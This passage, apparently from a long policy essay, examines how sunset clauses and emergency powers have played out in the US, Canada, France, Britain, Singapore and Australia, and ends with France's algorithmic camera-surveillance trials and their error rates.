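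Goitein has the stronger legal argument, but it does not fully answer Gerstell. The court took about five months to order Yahoo to comply after the government first asked it to in November 2007. A repeat should be much faster now that the court has ruled on the main question, but a few weeks without one large provider could still do the agencies some harm. Outsiders may not learn for years whether this happened in 2026, because the directives and the court's proceedings are secret.

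Both sides had reasons to describe the lapse as they did. If members believed that collection would stop on 12 June, they would be more likely to accept a renewal without reforms. If they believed that nothing would change until March, they could vote no with less fear of blame after an attack. Raskin told the House that surveillance would "continue unchanged". The savings clause therefore probably made the lapse both more likely and much less effective as a limit.

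### Where the law stands in December 2026

Section 702 was still lapsed in early December. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the Central Intelligence Agency asked Congress to restore and extend it, and warned that delay would put lives at risk.

Supporters hoped to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, before the newly elected Congress meets in January. They had done the same for the December 2023 extension. Negotiators had not agreed on this by 18 November. More than 25 civil society groups objected to adding the renewal so late, without a proper debate and vote.

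The timing matters because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants a renewal before the new Congress begins. He expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits until early 2027 (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Wyden told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

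If the current Congress does not act, the next one will have about ten weeks before the certifications expire. Supporters of the programme would then have to find votes for a new law by that deadline, when collection would actually stop.

### Two lapses that did end something

Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which the FBI and the National Security Agency had used to obtain business records, lapsed in March 2020. The House had passed a renewal a few days earlier, by 278 to 136. The Senate passed an amended version in May, by 80 to 16, but Trump threatened a veto and House leaders called off their vote. Congress had still not revived the power when it rewrote Section 702 in 2024.

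The savings clause for Section 215 lets the FBI keep using the expired power in any foreign intelligence investigation that began before the lapse, and for offences that began or occurred before it. The clause sets no final date. An investigation of a foreign spy service or a terrorist organisation can last for decades, and the old power could survive for as long as the investigation stays open.

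For new investigations, however, the lapse took effect at once. An older, narrower law came back into force. It covers only the records of transport companies, hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and it requires specific facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent. The FBI kept other ways to get information, including grand jury subpoenas in criminal cases. Losing Section 215 was also less disruptive in 2020 than it would have been a few years earlier, because the National Security Agency had shut down its troubled programme for collecting phone records in 2019.

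Surveillance under Section 702 can all continue for months after the expiry date, and then almost all of it stops on one day, whereas under Section 215 new uses stop immediately and existing ones end gradually. The Section 215 pattern is better at preventing growth because officials cannot extend the power to new cases, but it puts less pressure on Congress to decide. Congress ended the 2015 lapse, which had stopped bulk collection, within about a day, but it has left the 2020 lapse in place for years.

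Canada had even less to wind down. Its Anti-terrorism Act of 2001 created investigative hearings, in which a judge could make someone who had not been charged answer questions about terrorism. It also allowed preventive arrest, which let police hold someone for up to three days to prevent an attack. A judge could then impose conditions on that person for up to a year. Both powers would expire in early 2007 unless both houses of Parliament passed a resolution to extend them.

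The Conservative government asked for three more years, but it had no majority, and in February 2007 the House of Commons rejected the extension by 159 to 124. A narrow savings clause allowed a hearing that had already begun to finish, but police had to release anyone held under preventive arrest unless they had already brought that person before a judge. Police had nobody to release because they had never used preventive arrest. Prosecutors had obtained just one order for an investigative hearing, which never took place.

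That record made the powers easy to give up. No agency had built its work around them, and ministers could not point to a plot the powers had stopped. Supporters could still argue that an unused power might be needed one day, and kept trying to bring these two back. They succeeded in April 2013, after the Conservatives had won a majority. The final Commons vote came nine days after the Boston Marathon bombing.

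The sunset clause removed the powers for six years, and the government had to pass a new Act to restore them. Soon afterwards, in 2015, Parliament expanded preventive arrest beyond its original scope by making it easier to justify and raising the maximum detention to seven days.

### When a prohibition expires

In 2019 California passed AB 1215, which barred police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance with body cameras. The ban covered both live matching and later searches of recorded footage. It took effect in January 2020 and expired on 1 January 2023, after a bill to keep it, SB 1038, did not pass in 2022.

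As with Section 702, the legislature did not act in time and the law ended, but the end of AB 1215 allowed police to do more. Sunset clauses can end restrictions as well as powers, and when a restriction expires, officials can do what it prohibited unless another law prevents them. Some Californian cities, including San Francisco, had their own restrictions on facial recognition, and those remained.

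The end date also changes who benefits from delay. Opponents of Section 702 could win by blocking its renewal in either chamber. Supporters of California's ban needed majorities in both chambers and the governor's signature to keep it, while the police organisations that disliked it only needed the bill to fail. Elbridge Gerry thought the difficulty of passing laws would help people end a bad one, but in California it made a safeguard harder to keep.

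A temporary ban is also a poor way to learn about a technology. While it is in force, local police produce no evidence of how well the cameras identify people or how often they lead to a wrongful stop, so legislators have to rely on laboratory tests or on places that allow the technology. That can be enough if people elsewhere are collecting the evidence, and a ban can give them time to do so. California's three-year ban gave them little time. Axon, the largest American maker of body cameras, had said in 2019 that it would not put face matching on them for the time being. Police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face matching only in December 2025, almost three years after the ban had ended.

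California could have required the legislature to vote before police could start using facial recognition, so that the ban would have stayed in place if legislators didn't decide. As written, AB 1215 had no savings clause to protect even the footage that officers recorded while it was in force. From January 2023, nothing in it prevented police from running facial recognition on any of that footage they still had.

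## How emergency powers outlast the emergency

Emergency powers usually come with an end date, and governments have two common ways of keeping them past it. They can renew the emergency, as American presidents do every year, or have parliament copy the measures into ordinary law, as France did in 2017. Many pandemic measures did end, including most of Britain's Coronavirus Act and the contact-tracing apps in Singapore and Australia.

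### The emergency that began in 1979

In the early 1970s, a US Senate committee began studying what would happen if Congress ended a national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism". The committee found three other national emergencies still in effect, including one about a postal strike, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which cancelled the powers that rested on the old declarations and set rules for new ones.

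An emergency declared under the Act ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the preceding 90 days. Each house of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending it, according to the text reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. Romano Mazzoli, a supporter of the bill, told the House in 1975 that Congress would in future bear "the blame as well as the glory".

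Like a sunset clause, the Act ends an emergency by default, but the president, who usually wants to keep the power, can renew it with a one-page notice. President Carter declared the oldest emergency still in force on 14 November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage in Tehran. Iran released the last of the hostages in January 1981. President Trump issued the 47th renewal in November 2026. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) justifies it on the grounds that relations "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries are still carrying out their agreements of January 1981.

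The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations up to 24 June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly still in force, and the status of another seven was unclear. Most of the 47 support economic sanctions. A 1977 law lets the president freeze foreign property and block transactions, but only during a declared emergency, so ending the emergency would normally end the sanctions too. In July 2023 the House voted on proposals to end five such emergencies, concerning Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and none got more than 30 votes. Many members probably did not consider Congo an emergency in the everyday sense, but they wanted to keep the sanctions.

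Presidents have also put other emergencies to new uses. President George W. Bush declared an emergency three days after the attacks of September 2001 and used it to call up military reserves. In 2017, Trump amended Bush's order to let the armed forces recall retired officers, which the Pentagon linked to a shortage of Air Force pilots. In September 2026 he renewed the emergency, the 25th year in a row that a president had done so (Zhang, 2026, *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*).

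Automatic expiry still works when no president wants the power. President Obama declared an emergency over swine flu in October 2009, and it seems to have ended a year later because he did not renew it.

### Why Congress rarely ends an emergency

Under the original National Emergencies Act, Congress could end an emergency by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house but not the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress can override the executive only by passing a measure that the president can sign or veto. Congress therefore amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which meets that condition. As a result, a president with the support of 34 senators can keep an emergency going even if everyone else in Congress wants to end it.

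Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the amendment, argued that little had changed in practice, because a president and a congressional majority who disagreed would reach "the same point of impasse" either way. He was right about the law as the Court had left it, but under the original design the majority would have won.

The difference mattered in February 2019, when Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border to pay for a wall. The House voted to end the emergency by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41, so under the 1976 rules it would have lasted a month. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of the two thirds needed to override him. Congress tried again that autumn and failed in the same way. As with the 2021 House vote on the Iraq authorisation, some members may have voted more freely because they did not expect their votes to settle the matter.

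President Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office, five days after Trump had renewed it. Trump declared another on the day he returned to office in 2025. Each president needed only his own signature. Both houses of Congress had earlier voted twice to end the first emergency, but it remained in force.

Congress has also weakened its own part of the procedure. It treats voting at the six-monthly review as optional, and the House can switch off the fast-track process meant to force a vote, as it did for the border emergency in 2019 and the COVID-19 emergency in 2021. The Senate voted twice in 2022 to end the COVID-19 emergency, but the House did not take up either resolution.

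By February 2025 members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end emergencies, and only one had become law. It ended the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, after three years. Biden, who signed it, had already announced that the emergency would end on 11 May, so the resolution shortened the emergency by about a month.

Courts offer limited help. Diamond (2026) explains in *One Emergency After Another* that they often decline to judge whether an emergency exists, though they do check whether a president has exceeded the powers that come with it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the global tariffs that Trump had based on an emergency over the trade deficit, but he renewed the emergency itself in March. Diamond is most concerned about powers that require only a declaration, since courts have almost no standard for judging their use. One of Diamond's examples is the "energy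 emergency" of January 2025, which federal agencies have used to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Trump extended it for a second year without further explanation.

The House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* (2024) would have ended an emergency unless the president ordered its renewal and Congress passed a law approving it. This would have given opponents back the blocking power they lost in *Chadha*. Given the votes of July 2023, it might have changed little for the sanctions emergencies except the workload, and Congress might have ended up approving dozens of them in a batch.

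### France's two years of emergency

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law from the Algerian war. Prefects, who represent the state in each area, could order home searches without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes for up to twelve hours a day.

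The government could maintain the emergency for only twelve days on its own authority. After that, each extension required a new law. This is much more demanding than the American notice, but parliament still passed six such laws.

| Extension passed | New end date | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 26 February 2016 | The Paris attacks |
| February 2016 | 26 May 2016 | Continuing threat |
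| May 2016 | 26 July 2016 | European football championship and Tour de France |
| July 2016 | January 2017 | The attack in Nice |
| December 2016 | 15 July 2017 | Presidential and parliamentary elections |
| July 2017 | 1 November 2017 | Time to pass a permanent replacement |

Police carried out more than 3,000 searches in the first three months and only about 1,000 more over the rest of the two years. Few of the searches led to terrorism cases. Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the Assemblée nationale's scrutiny of the emergency, said in January 2016 that the special measures seemed to have already delivered most of the benefit that could be expected of them. Two weeks later he became justice minister in the government that asked for the February extension.

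The emergency nearly ended in July 2016. The May extension had left out the power to search homes, and on 14 July Hollande announced that he would let the emergency expire on the 26th. That evening a man drove a lorry into the crowds in Nice and killed 86 people. Within a week parliament had extended the emergency by six months, the longest term so far, and restored the search power.

The 1955 law had another safeguard, which ended any extension fifteen days after the government resigned. Manuel Valls resigned as prime minister in December 2016 to run for president, so parliament had to vote on a new extension a month early. In the law granting that extension, parliament also suspended the safeguard for the coming elections, so that a change of government would not end the emergency.

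Officials also used the emergency powers for purposes unrelated to the attacks. They put environmental activists under house arrest during the 2015 Paris climate conference. Amnesty International counted 639 orders issued in the first eighteen months to keep specific people away from protests, most of them protests against a new labour law.

### From emergency to ordinary law

President Emmanuel Macron, elected in May 2017, promised to end the emergency. His government ended it by moving four of the emergency measures, in narrower form, into the law on internal security and counterterrorism of 30 October 2017, known as SILT.

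| Measure | During the emergency | Under SILT |
|---|---|---|
| Home searches | A prefect's order was enough | A judge must approve the search first |
| Controls on individuals | Confinement at home for up to 12 hours a day | Confinement to an area at least as large as a municipality, with reporting to police up to once a day, for a year at most |
| Places of worship | Closure could last as long as the emergency | Closure for up to six months, to prevent terrorism |
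| Security zones | Prefects could restrict people's movements | Prefects can set up perimeters with searches around places or events at risk of terrorism |

The new law kept only some of the emergency powers. It left out those that officials had used against protesters, and it limited the four measures to preventing terrorism. Still, the interior minister could now control the movements of someone whom no court had convicted, even outside a state of emergency. Parliament had also been voting every few months on whether to continue the emergency, while SILT let the measures run for three years.

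The four measures were due to expire at the end of 2020. The government asked for another year, arguing that the pandemic had left too little time for a proper debate, and parliament gave it seven months. On 30 July 2021, a day before the new deadline, a further law made all four permanent. It also let prefects who had shut a place of worship close premises connected with it. Parliament had wanted to raise the maximum length of the individual controls to two years for some people leaving prison, but the Constitutional Council, which reviews new laws, rejected that part.

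The measures have since become part of ordinary policing for large events. In *Bilan des jeux olympiques et paralympiques dans le domaine de la sécurité*, the deputies Martineau and Peu (2025) report that prefects set up 88 protection perimeters for the 2024 Paris Olympics and Paralympics. They call the use of administrative measures against suspected threats during the Games massive and unprecedented, but attribute the good security results mainly to the number of police, soldiers and guards on the streets. They still suggest adding more targeted powers to the existing ones.

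A 2023 law put the Paris police prefect in charge of security across the whole region, but only for the Games. Martineau and Peu thought this had worked well, and their report also recommends reviving the measure for other large events. The power would persist in a milder way, because it would lapse after each event and someone would have to justify it each time.

### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020. Most of it was set to expire after two years, though ministers could end parts sooner or extend them by six months. The government also accepted an amendment requiring Parliament to review the act every six months, as Prospect reported at the time.

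At each review the House of Commons had to accept or reject all the temporary provisions together. It kept them by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020 and by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and approved them again that October. The reviews never ended a power directly, but they gave ministers a regular deadline to explain why they still needed each one. Ministers dropped emergency changes to mental health law in England that they had never brought into force. In 2021 they ended twelve provisions early, and later that year removed the police powers to detain people who might be infectious. The Crown Prosecution Service had found that every charge it reviewed under those powers was wrong.

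Most of the remaining provisions expired in March 2022. A few, including some on remote court hearings, lasted another six months while permanent replacements came into force. Courts had grown used to video links and wanted to keep them, so these measures became ordinary law, as in France, but with far less controversy.

Ministers can still impose a lockdown in England even though the Coronavirus Act has ended. They made England's pandemic lockdown rules mainly under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which has no end date. A member who voted against the Coronavirus Act to end lockdowns would therefore not have ended them, even if the vote had succeeded.

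Scotland set a stricter eighteen-month limit on its own coronavirus law. Before the limit ran out in 2021, the Scottish Parliament passed a new Act that dropped some provisions and extended others. In 2022 the Parliament gave ministers a permanent power to make public health rules, similar to the power that already existed in England. The limit forced legislators to choose which measures to keep, but it didn't prevent the most important one from becoming permanent.

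### Two contact-tracing apps

Singapore launched its TraceTogether app in March 2020. Phones that came near each other exchanged encrypted codes by Bluetooth, and a person who tested positive could upload the record to help health officials find their contacts. Ministers assured the public that officials would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021 nearly 80 percent of residents had the app or a small device that did the same job, partly because the government planned to require one or the other for entry to many public places.

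That month a minister told parliament that police could obtain the data under the ordinary law of criminal procedure. They had already done so once, in a murder investigation. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the earlier assurance, said he had not been thinking of that law when he gave it. After a public outcry, parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. The original promise failed because nobody had put it into a law that overrode the existing police powers.

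Australia had done this from the beginning. It launched a similar app, COVIDSafe, in April 2020, and the next month it passed a law that made using the data for almost anything except contact tracing a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The law overrode other statutes, so police could not get the data with a warrant. It also required the government to delete the central data once the health minister decided the app was no longer needed.

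Western Australia's experience shows how much the COVIDSafe law mattered. The law did not cover the state's own app for checking in at shops and restaurants, and police obtained check-in data for criminal investigations despite assurances to the public. The state had to pass a law in June 2021 to stop them.

COVIDSafe was also not very useful. By the time the government shut it down in August 2022, it had cost about A$21 million and identified two infected people whom human contact tracers had not already found. TraceTogether seems to have worked better. Officials credited it with shortening contact tracing from four days to less than a day and a half. Singapore nevertheless stopped requiring it in most places in 2022 and closed it in February 2023. The government said it had deleted the data, except for records from the murder case.

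### Why some measures ended and others stayed

A visible end to the threat made it easier to end the COVID-19 emergency powers. By 2022 vaccines had made the disease much less deadly, and people could see this in hospital admissions and deaths. France had no comparable figures to show that terrorism was over, and within hours the Nice attack made Hollande's announcement that the state of emergency would end look premature. But a visible end is not enough if the power has acquired another use. The Tehran hostages came home in 1981, but the US emergency declared over their capture is still in force because it supports other arrangements with Iran.

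Low usefulness only partly explains why some emergency measures end and others persist. It made COVIDSafe easy to abandon, but TraceTogether also closed, although it seems to have been much more useful. French home searches survived in a narrower form despite producing few terrorism cases. Officials can defend a search power by arguing that it might prevent a single attack, but they cannot make a similar argument for a contact-tracing app that finds almost no contacts.

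The measures that stayed were usually still useful to an agency after the emergency. The US Treasury administers sanctions, the French interior ministry watches suspected extremists, and British courts hold remote hearings. Health departments had no reason to trace everyone's contacts once they had stopped asking those contacts to isolate. Singapore's police did have a possible use for contact-tracing data, but a tracing app is of little use to detectives if people no longer carry it. Sanctions and home searches do not depend on the public's cooperation in this way.

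Inferring that an agency wanted a power from the fact that the power survived can be circular. A fairer test is what the agency was doing before the end date. By mid-2017, French officials had used emergency powers at a climate conference and at labour protests, and had extended the state of emergency to cover sports events and elections, so there was already good reason to doubt that they would give up all of those powers.

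## France's trials of algorithmic surveillance

France has run two long trials of software that searches for threats in data about the general public. The intelligence algorithm, which Parliament allowed in 2015, scans records of phone and internet connections. In the camera trial, which Parliament allowed in 2023 with the Paris Olympics in mind, software analyses surveillance footage as it comes in. Both trials had an end date from the start, but Parliament removed the algorithm's in 2021 and has extended the camera trial to the end of 2030.

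The camera trial is much better documented because an evaluation committee published alert counts and error rates. The trial also lapsed for almost a year, against the wishes of the government and the majority that had voted to extend it.

### The intelligence algorithm

In July 2015, six months after the attacks on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* and a kosher supermarket in Paris, Parliament passed an intelligence law that let the government run automated analysis on the networks of phone and internet companies. The software searches connection data, which show who contacted whom and when but not what they said, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist threat. The patterns are secret, and opponents soon called the systems "black boxes".

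The prime minister must approve each algorithm, after an opinion from the CNCTR, the commission that oversees French intelligence techniques. The first approval lasts two months. While the algorithm runs, the intelligence service does not know whose connections it is analysing. If the software finds a match, the service must ask for separate approval to learn who the person is.

| Law | What the algorithms may look for | End date |
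|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Terrorist threats | End of 2018 |
| October 2017 | No change | End of 2020 |
| December 2020 | No change | End of 2021 |
| July 2021 | Terrorist threats, now also using full web addresses | None |
| July 2024 | Also foreign interference and threats to national defence | 2028, for the new purposes |
| June 2025 | Also organised crime, including drug trafficking | 2028, for the new purpose |

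Parliament had almost no results to consider when it first moved the end date. The CNCTR reported that the first algorithm was approved in October 2017, more than two years after the law. That same month Parliament passed the SILT law, which kept parts of the state of emergency and extended the algorithm trial by two years. The extension was defensible, since little more than a year of use remained before the original 2018 deadline, but it meant that no one had to judge by then whether the method worked.

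The December 2020 law that extended the trial also prolonged the SILT measures during the pandemic. By then the CNCTR counted three algorithms in operation. That count is a poor measure of how many people they affected, because a single algorithm can scan the connections of a very large number of people.

When Parliament removed the end date in 2021, it also let the algorithms analyse full web addresses. An address can reveal which article someone read or what they searched for, so it is much closer to content than a list of calls. In June 2025, the Constitutional Council struck down the analysis of full web addresses when it reviewed the law that extended the algorithms to organised crime. The Council considered the question because Parliament wanted another expansion, as the permanent version had no deadline that would have prompted a review.

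The purposes that Parliament added in 2024 and 2025 are themselves trials. The original trial covered terrorism, and once it had become permanent, legislators could present each new purpose as a limited addition to an established method. The RIPOST law, a wide-ranging public-order law from August 2026, also lets intelligence services run algorithms on vehicle movements recorded by roadside number-plate readers, according to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026). The group, which campaigns for digital rights and opposes both trials, adds that the state may now keep this data for a year.

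### What the camera software does

SNCF, the national railway, has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them, according to the Comité d’évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), the report of a committee that Parliament created to evaluate the camera trial. Software can help by pointing staff to the right screen at the right moment, and some towns and transport companies were already using it although its legality was uncertain. The law of 19 May 2023 on the Olympics permitted it as a trial until 31 March 2025.

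An alert comes about in four steps.

1. The supplier trains the software in advance on short video clips, some of which show the kind of event it should detect. The software does not go on learning once it is in use.
2. Staff choose the cameras and mark out the area to watch on each camera's picture. They also set thresholds, such as how many people per square metre count as too many.
3. The software analyses the images as they arrive and sends an alert when it detects an event. In the versions that France tested, the alert did not show which part of the picture had set it off.
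4. A person looks at the screen and decides whether to do anything.

A decree of August 2023 allowed the software to detect eight kinds of event: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, entry into a forbidden area, a person on the ground after a fall, sudden crowd movements, excessive crowd density and fires. The law banned facial recognition and other biometric processing, and links to other databases of personal information. The software could therefore flag an abandoned suitcase but not search for its owner. Staff could still follow somebody by eye from one camera to the next, as they can with ordinary cameras.

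The trial had other time limits besides its end date. A prefect had to authorise each use for a particular event at serious risk, and each authorisation lasted a month at most but could be renewed. Users could keep data for no more than twelve months, and could keep none after the trial ended.

The Constitutional Council upheld the trial in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023), relying on many of these limits, including the restriction to certain events. It also tightened one of them. Under the law as written, a prefect "may" end an authorisation once the reasons for it have gone, but the Council ruled that the prefect must end it immediately.

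The trial was in some ways narrower than law-abiding organisations had planned. SNCF and RATP, the Paris transport operator, cancelled tests in a European project whose software could look for a person by clothing colour or general shape. In June 2024 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, rejected an urgent challenge by Veesion, which sells software that detects suspicious gestures in shops. The data protection authority, the CNIL, had found that the product broke the rules, and Veesion could not rely on the Olympic trial because its software was unrelated to securing events.

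### Alerts and errors

The first operational use was at a Black Eyed Peas concert on 19 April 2024, eleven months after the law. Half of the trial's legal term had passed by then, most of it spent drafting the decree, choosing suppliers and testing their products. Between April and December, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and the city of Cannes used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The trial cost about €880,000 in total. Cannes tested software from Videtics, and the other three all used the same software from Wintics.

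The committee collected the following figures.

| User and period | Type of event | Alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd density | 401 | 42 (10%) |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Wrong direction | 21 | 0 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Fire | 7 | 3 (43%) |
| Paris police, Paralympics | Crowd movement | 2 | 0 |
| RATP, Olympics | Forbidden area | 1,546 | 324 (21%) |
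| RATP, Olympics | Crowd density | 346 | 41 (12%) |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 151 (78%) |
| SNCF, six events | Forbidden area | 893 | 233 (26%) |
| SNCF, six events | Abandoned object | 629 | 423 (67%) |

The Paris police collected no statistics during the Olympics, on the grounds that officers were not yet familiar enough with the software. Users also applied their own definitions of a false alarm, so small differences between their results mean little. But the software's performance differed greatly and consistently between types of event. It was reasonably good at detecting that someone had crossed a line, and poor at recognising an abandoned bag.

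Abandoned bags are difficult to detect because the software has to work out whether an object belongs to anyone nearby. It missed owners who were sitting down, standing just outside the picture or wearing clothes the colour of the floor. It also mistook benches, bins, puddles and reflections for luggage, and sometimes classified seated people, particularly homeless people, as abandoned objects. The committee found no discriminatory use but warned that this last error could lead staff to target homeless people if they used the software for something other than its legal purpose.

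The software was even worse at detecting fires and fallen people. It mistook car lights, illuminated signs and fountains at sunset for fires, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person on the ground. The Paris police had so many false alarms about fallen people during the set-up phase that they did not use that function in live operations.

Correct alerts were often useless. At RATP during the Olympics, 1,569 alerts were technically correct, but staff passed only 14 to the security control room. Many of the others were for the company's own workers, who were allowed in the tunnels. Of SNCF's 102 correct alerts for abandoned objects during the Games, 81 were for things like mops and cleaning machines, leaving 21 that needed checking.

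The trial started worst in Cannes, where the software raised 37,194 alarms from at most 17 cameras during the film festival in May 2024. Staff dealt with 25,639 of them, none of which required anyone to go to the scene. The results improved later in the year, after the city chose better camera positions, raised the thresholds and worked more closely with the supplier. At the Christmas market, the software recognised soldiers' rifles that it had missed in May. At the funfair, it detected a blunt katana that somebody had won at a stall, and municipal police went to investigate.

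### Few interventions

The committee looked for cases in which staff had to step in and would not have noticed the danger without the software. It found one for the Paris police and seven for SNCF. Over the whole trial, RATP sent 62 alerts to its control room for a further check, and a few led to action on the ground. In Cannes, the only case involved a katana.

These numbers are a weak measure of the software's value. An alert may let staff rule out a problem on screen without sending anyone. The Olympics also had an exceptional number of police and security staff, so somebody was usually there to notice trouble first. At one stadium, the committee saw that a camera running the software was pointed at a side entrance that police officers were already guarding.

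The software seemed most useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, an Olympic site east of Paris, where it covered a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols. Officers on bicycles could reach an intruder quickly, and a drone could check an alert before they arrived. SNCF did not use the software in stations with plenty of security staff or in stations where nobody could have responded in time. The software helps only where there are too few people to see everything but enough to act on an alert, and those conditions were uncommon at the Olympics.

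The committee described the operational value as "limited but real". It also said that the trial was too narrow, and involved too few products, to support a general judgement on AI cameras. The committee included independent academics, members of Parliament and the head of the national police, which used the software. All the services that used it wanted to continue.

### The events that nobody counted

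The error rates above show how often an alert was wrong, but not how many real events the software missed, which nobody measured systematically. If passengers left 60 objects in view of the RATP cameras during the Olympics, the 42 correct alerts would mean that the software found 70 percent of them. If passengers left 420, it would have found only 10 percent, but the share of false alarms would still be 78 percent.

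To find events the software missed, someone has to watch the same footage, or at least a sample of it, and compare what they see with the software's detections. The committee asked for this several times, but only some users did it, and only occasionally. It would also have liked staff to stage events, such as leaving a bag on a platform or walking into a forbidden area. A few such tests would have required few resources and no real emergency.

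At Vaires-sur-Marne, the committee learned that the software had spotted two police patrols in the detection area. Nobody had checked whether the software had missed any others until the committee asked, and there had been only two. SNCF searched its incident reports but found none that matched the cameras and events it had selected. When passengers had difficulties at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, none of the cameras set up to detect crowding had a suitable view.

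The lack of these figures matters more because users had often set high thresholds to spare their staff false alarms. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics. A threshold this high almost automatically produces a low false-alarm rate, but the software may then miss the events it is meant to detect.

### The Senate's conclusion and the lapse

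The Senate's law committee reviewed the trial in February 2025, six weeks before it was due to end. The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025) found the results too limited and patchy to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. The committee recommended another trial, with longer use outside big events, in clearly defined places at serious risk. It also wanted users to have more choice of software, better training for staff and a legal guarantee of the evaluation committee's independence. It praised the trial as a rare case of a real experiment whose outcome officials had not already decided.

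The senators were partly right, since quiet, thinly policed places would test the software better than an Olympic stadium did. But under the 2023 law the permission expired by default, so inconclusive results would have ended the trial. The senators treated them as a reason to continue it. If weak evidence always leads to an extension, the people who want the software have little reason to pay for tests that might count against it.

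Parliament tried to extend the trial to the end of 2027 by adding a clause to a bill on transport security. The trial expired on 31 March 2025, before the Constitutional Council ruled on the clause. The French constitution requires an amendment to have at least an indirect link to the bill it changes. On 24 April, the Council found no such link and struck out the clause (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). The rest of the bill became law four days later (*Loi no 2025-379 du 28 avril 2025*, Journal officiel, 2025).

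Parliament could still extend the trial again in a suitable bill, because the Council had not ruled the cameras themselves unlawful. But the rule on unrelated amendments made the end date harder to postpone than it would have been in the United States, where Congress has extended surveillance powers in the annual defence bill. The French government had to wait for its bill on the 2030 Winter Olympics, and the trial resumed only in March 2026.

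Prefects could therefore no longer authorise use under the trial, and lawful use stopped for almost a year. The users had continued until close to the deadline, and La Quadrature cites a Paris police order that covered SNCF for two matches on 15 and 16 March 2025. There is no sign that the four official users continued illegally after that month, though the lack of legal authority does not prove that everyone switched the software off.

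Outside the trial, some use seems never to have stopped. The evaluation committee had already heard that local authorities were still using unlawful systems, and that suppliers that had lost the official tender were still offering them. One department was fighting in court to keep such a system on the Saint-Nazaire bridge. In the Assemblée nationale's *Deuxième séance du mercredi 17 décembre 2025* (2025), an opponent of the extension said that towns already had the software, in breach of the law. The end date probably most affected the organisations that officials were already watching most closely.

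### Two extensions in 2026

The March 2026 law kept the existing framework and set a new end date. Only five months later, the RIPOST law changed much more.

| Law | Where the software may be used | Length of each authorisation | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | At sports, leisure and cultural events at particular risk, and on transport serving them | One month, renewable | 31 March 2025 |
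| April 2025 | Extension struck down | None | 31 December 2027, never in force |
| March 2026 | As in 2023 | One month, renewable | 31 December 2027 |
| August 2026 | Also in and around public buildings and places at particular risk, from a list that the interior minister draws up | One month for events and three for places at risk in exceptional circumstances, both renewable; longer for places permanently at risk | 31 December 2030 |

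The 2027 expiry date was an odd choice for a law about the Winter Olympics, because it fell more than two years before the Games. The rapporteur for the security part of the bill told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that there had been too little time to prepare the camera software in 2024. That was a good reason to start early, but starting early also made another extension very likely, since few governments would spend two years preparing a system for the Olympics and then let its authorisation expire before the Games began.

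The Sénat (2026) was already debating that extension on 20 May, about two months after the trial had resumed, so there was almost no new experience to learn from. The article then dropped out of the bill, and in July the government tabled an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore it. Green and Socialist deputies proposed keeping the 2027 date. The Greens argued that no evaluation had convincingly shown the software to be effective, and the Socialists also cited the results of the trial, but the later date prevailed. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026), and the extension survived.

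The new wording ties the software less closely to events. In 2023 its sole purpose was to secure particular gatherings. The text that the Sénat adopted on 21 July 2026 changes the purpose to preventing terrorism and serious threats to people's safety, and allows the software wherever a listed building or place faces such a risk. It also replaces the list of services that could respond to an alert with the phrase "competent security services".

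In the Senate's text, the three-month limit applies only to places that are at risk because of exceptional circumstances. If a place is permanently at risk, the authorisation lasts as long as the permit for its cameras. French camera permits can run for five years, which is longer than the trial now has left, so a prefect would not have to consider renewing authorisations for those places before the end of 2030. The text requires an authorisation to be suspended once the reasons for it have gone, but that may never happen if the risk is permanent by definition.

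### Whether it is still a trial

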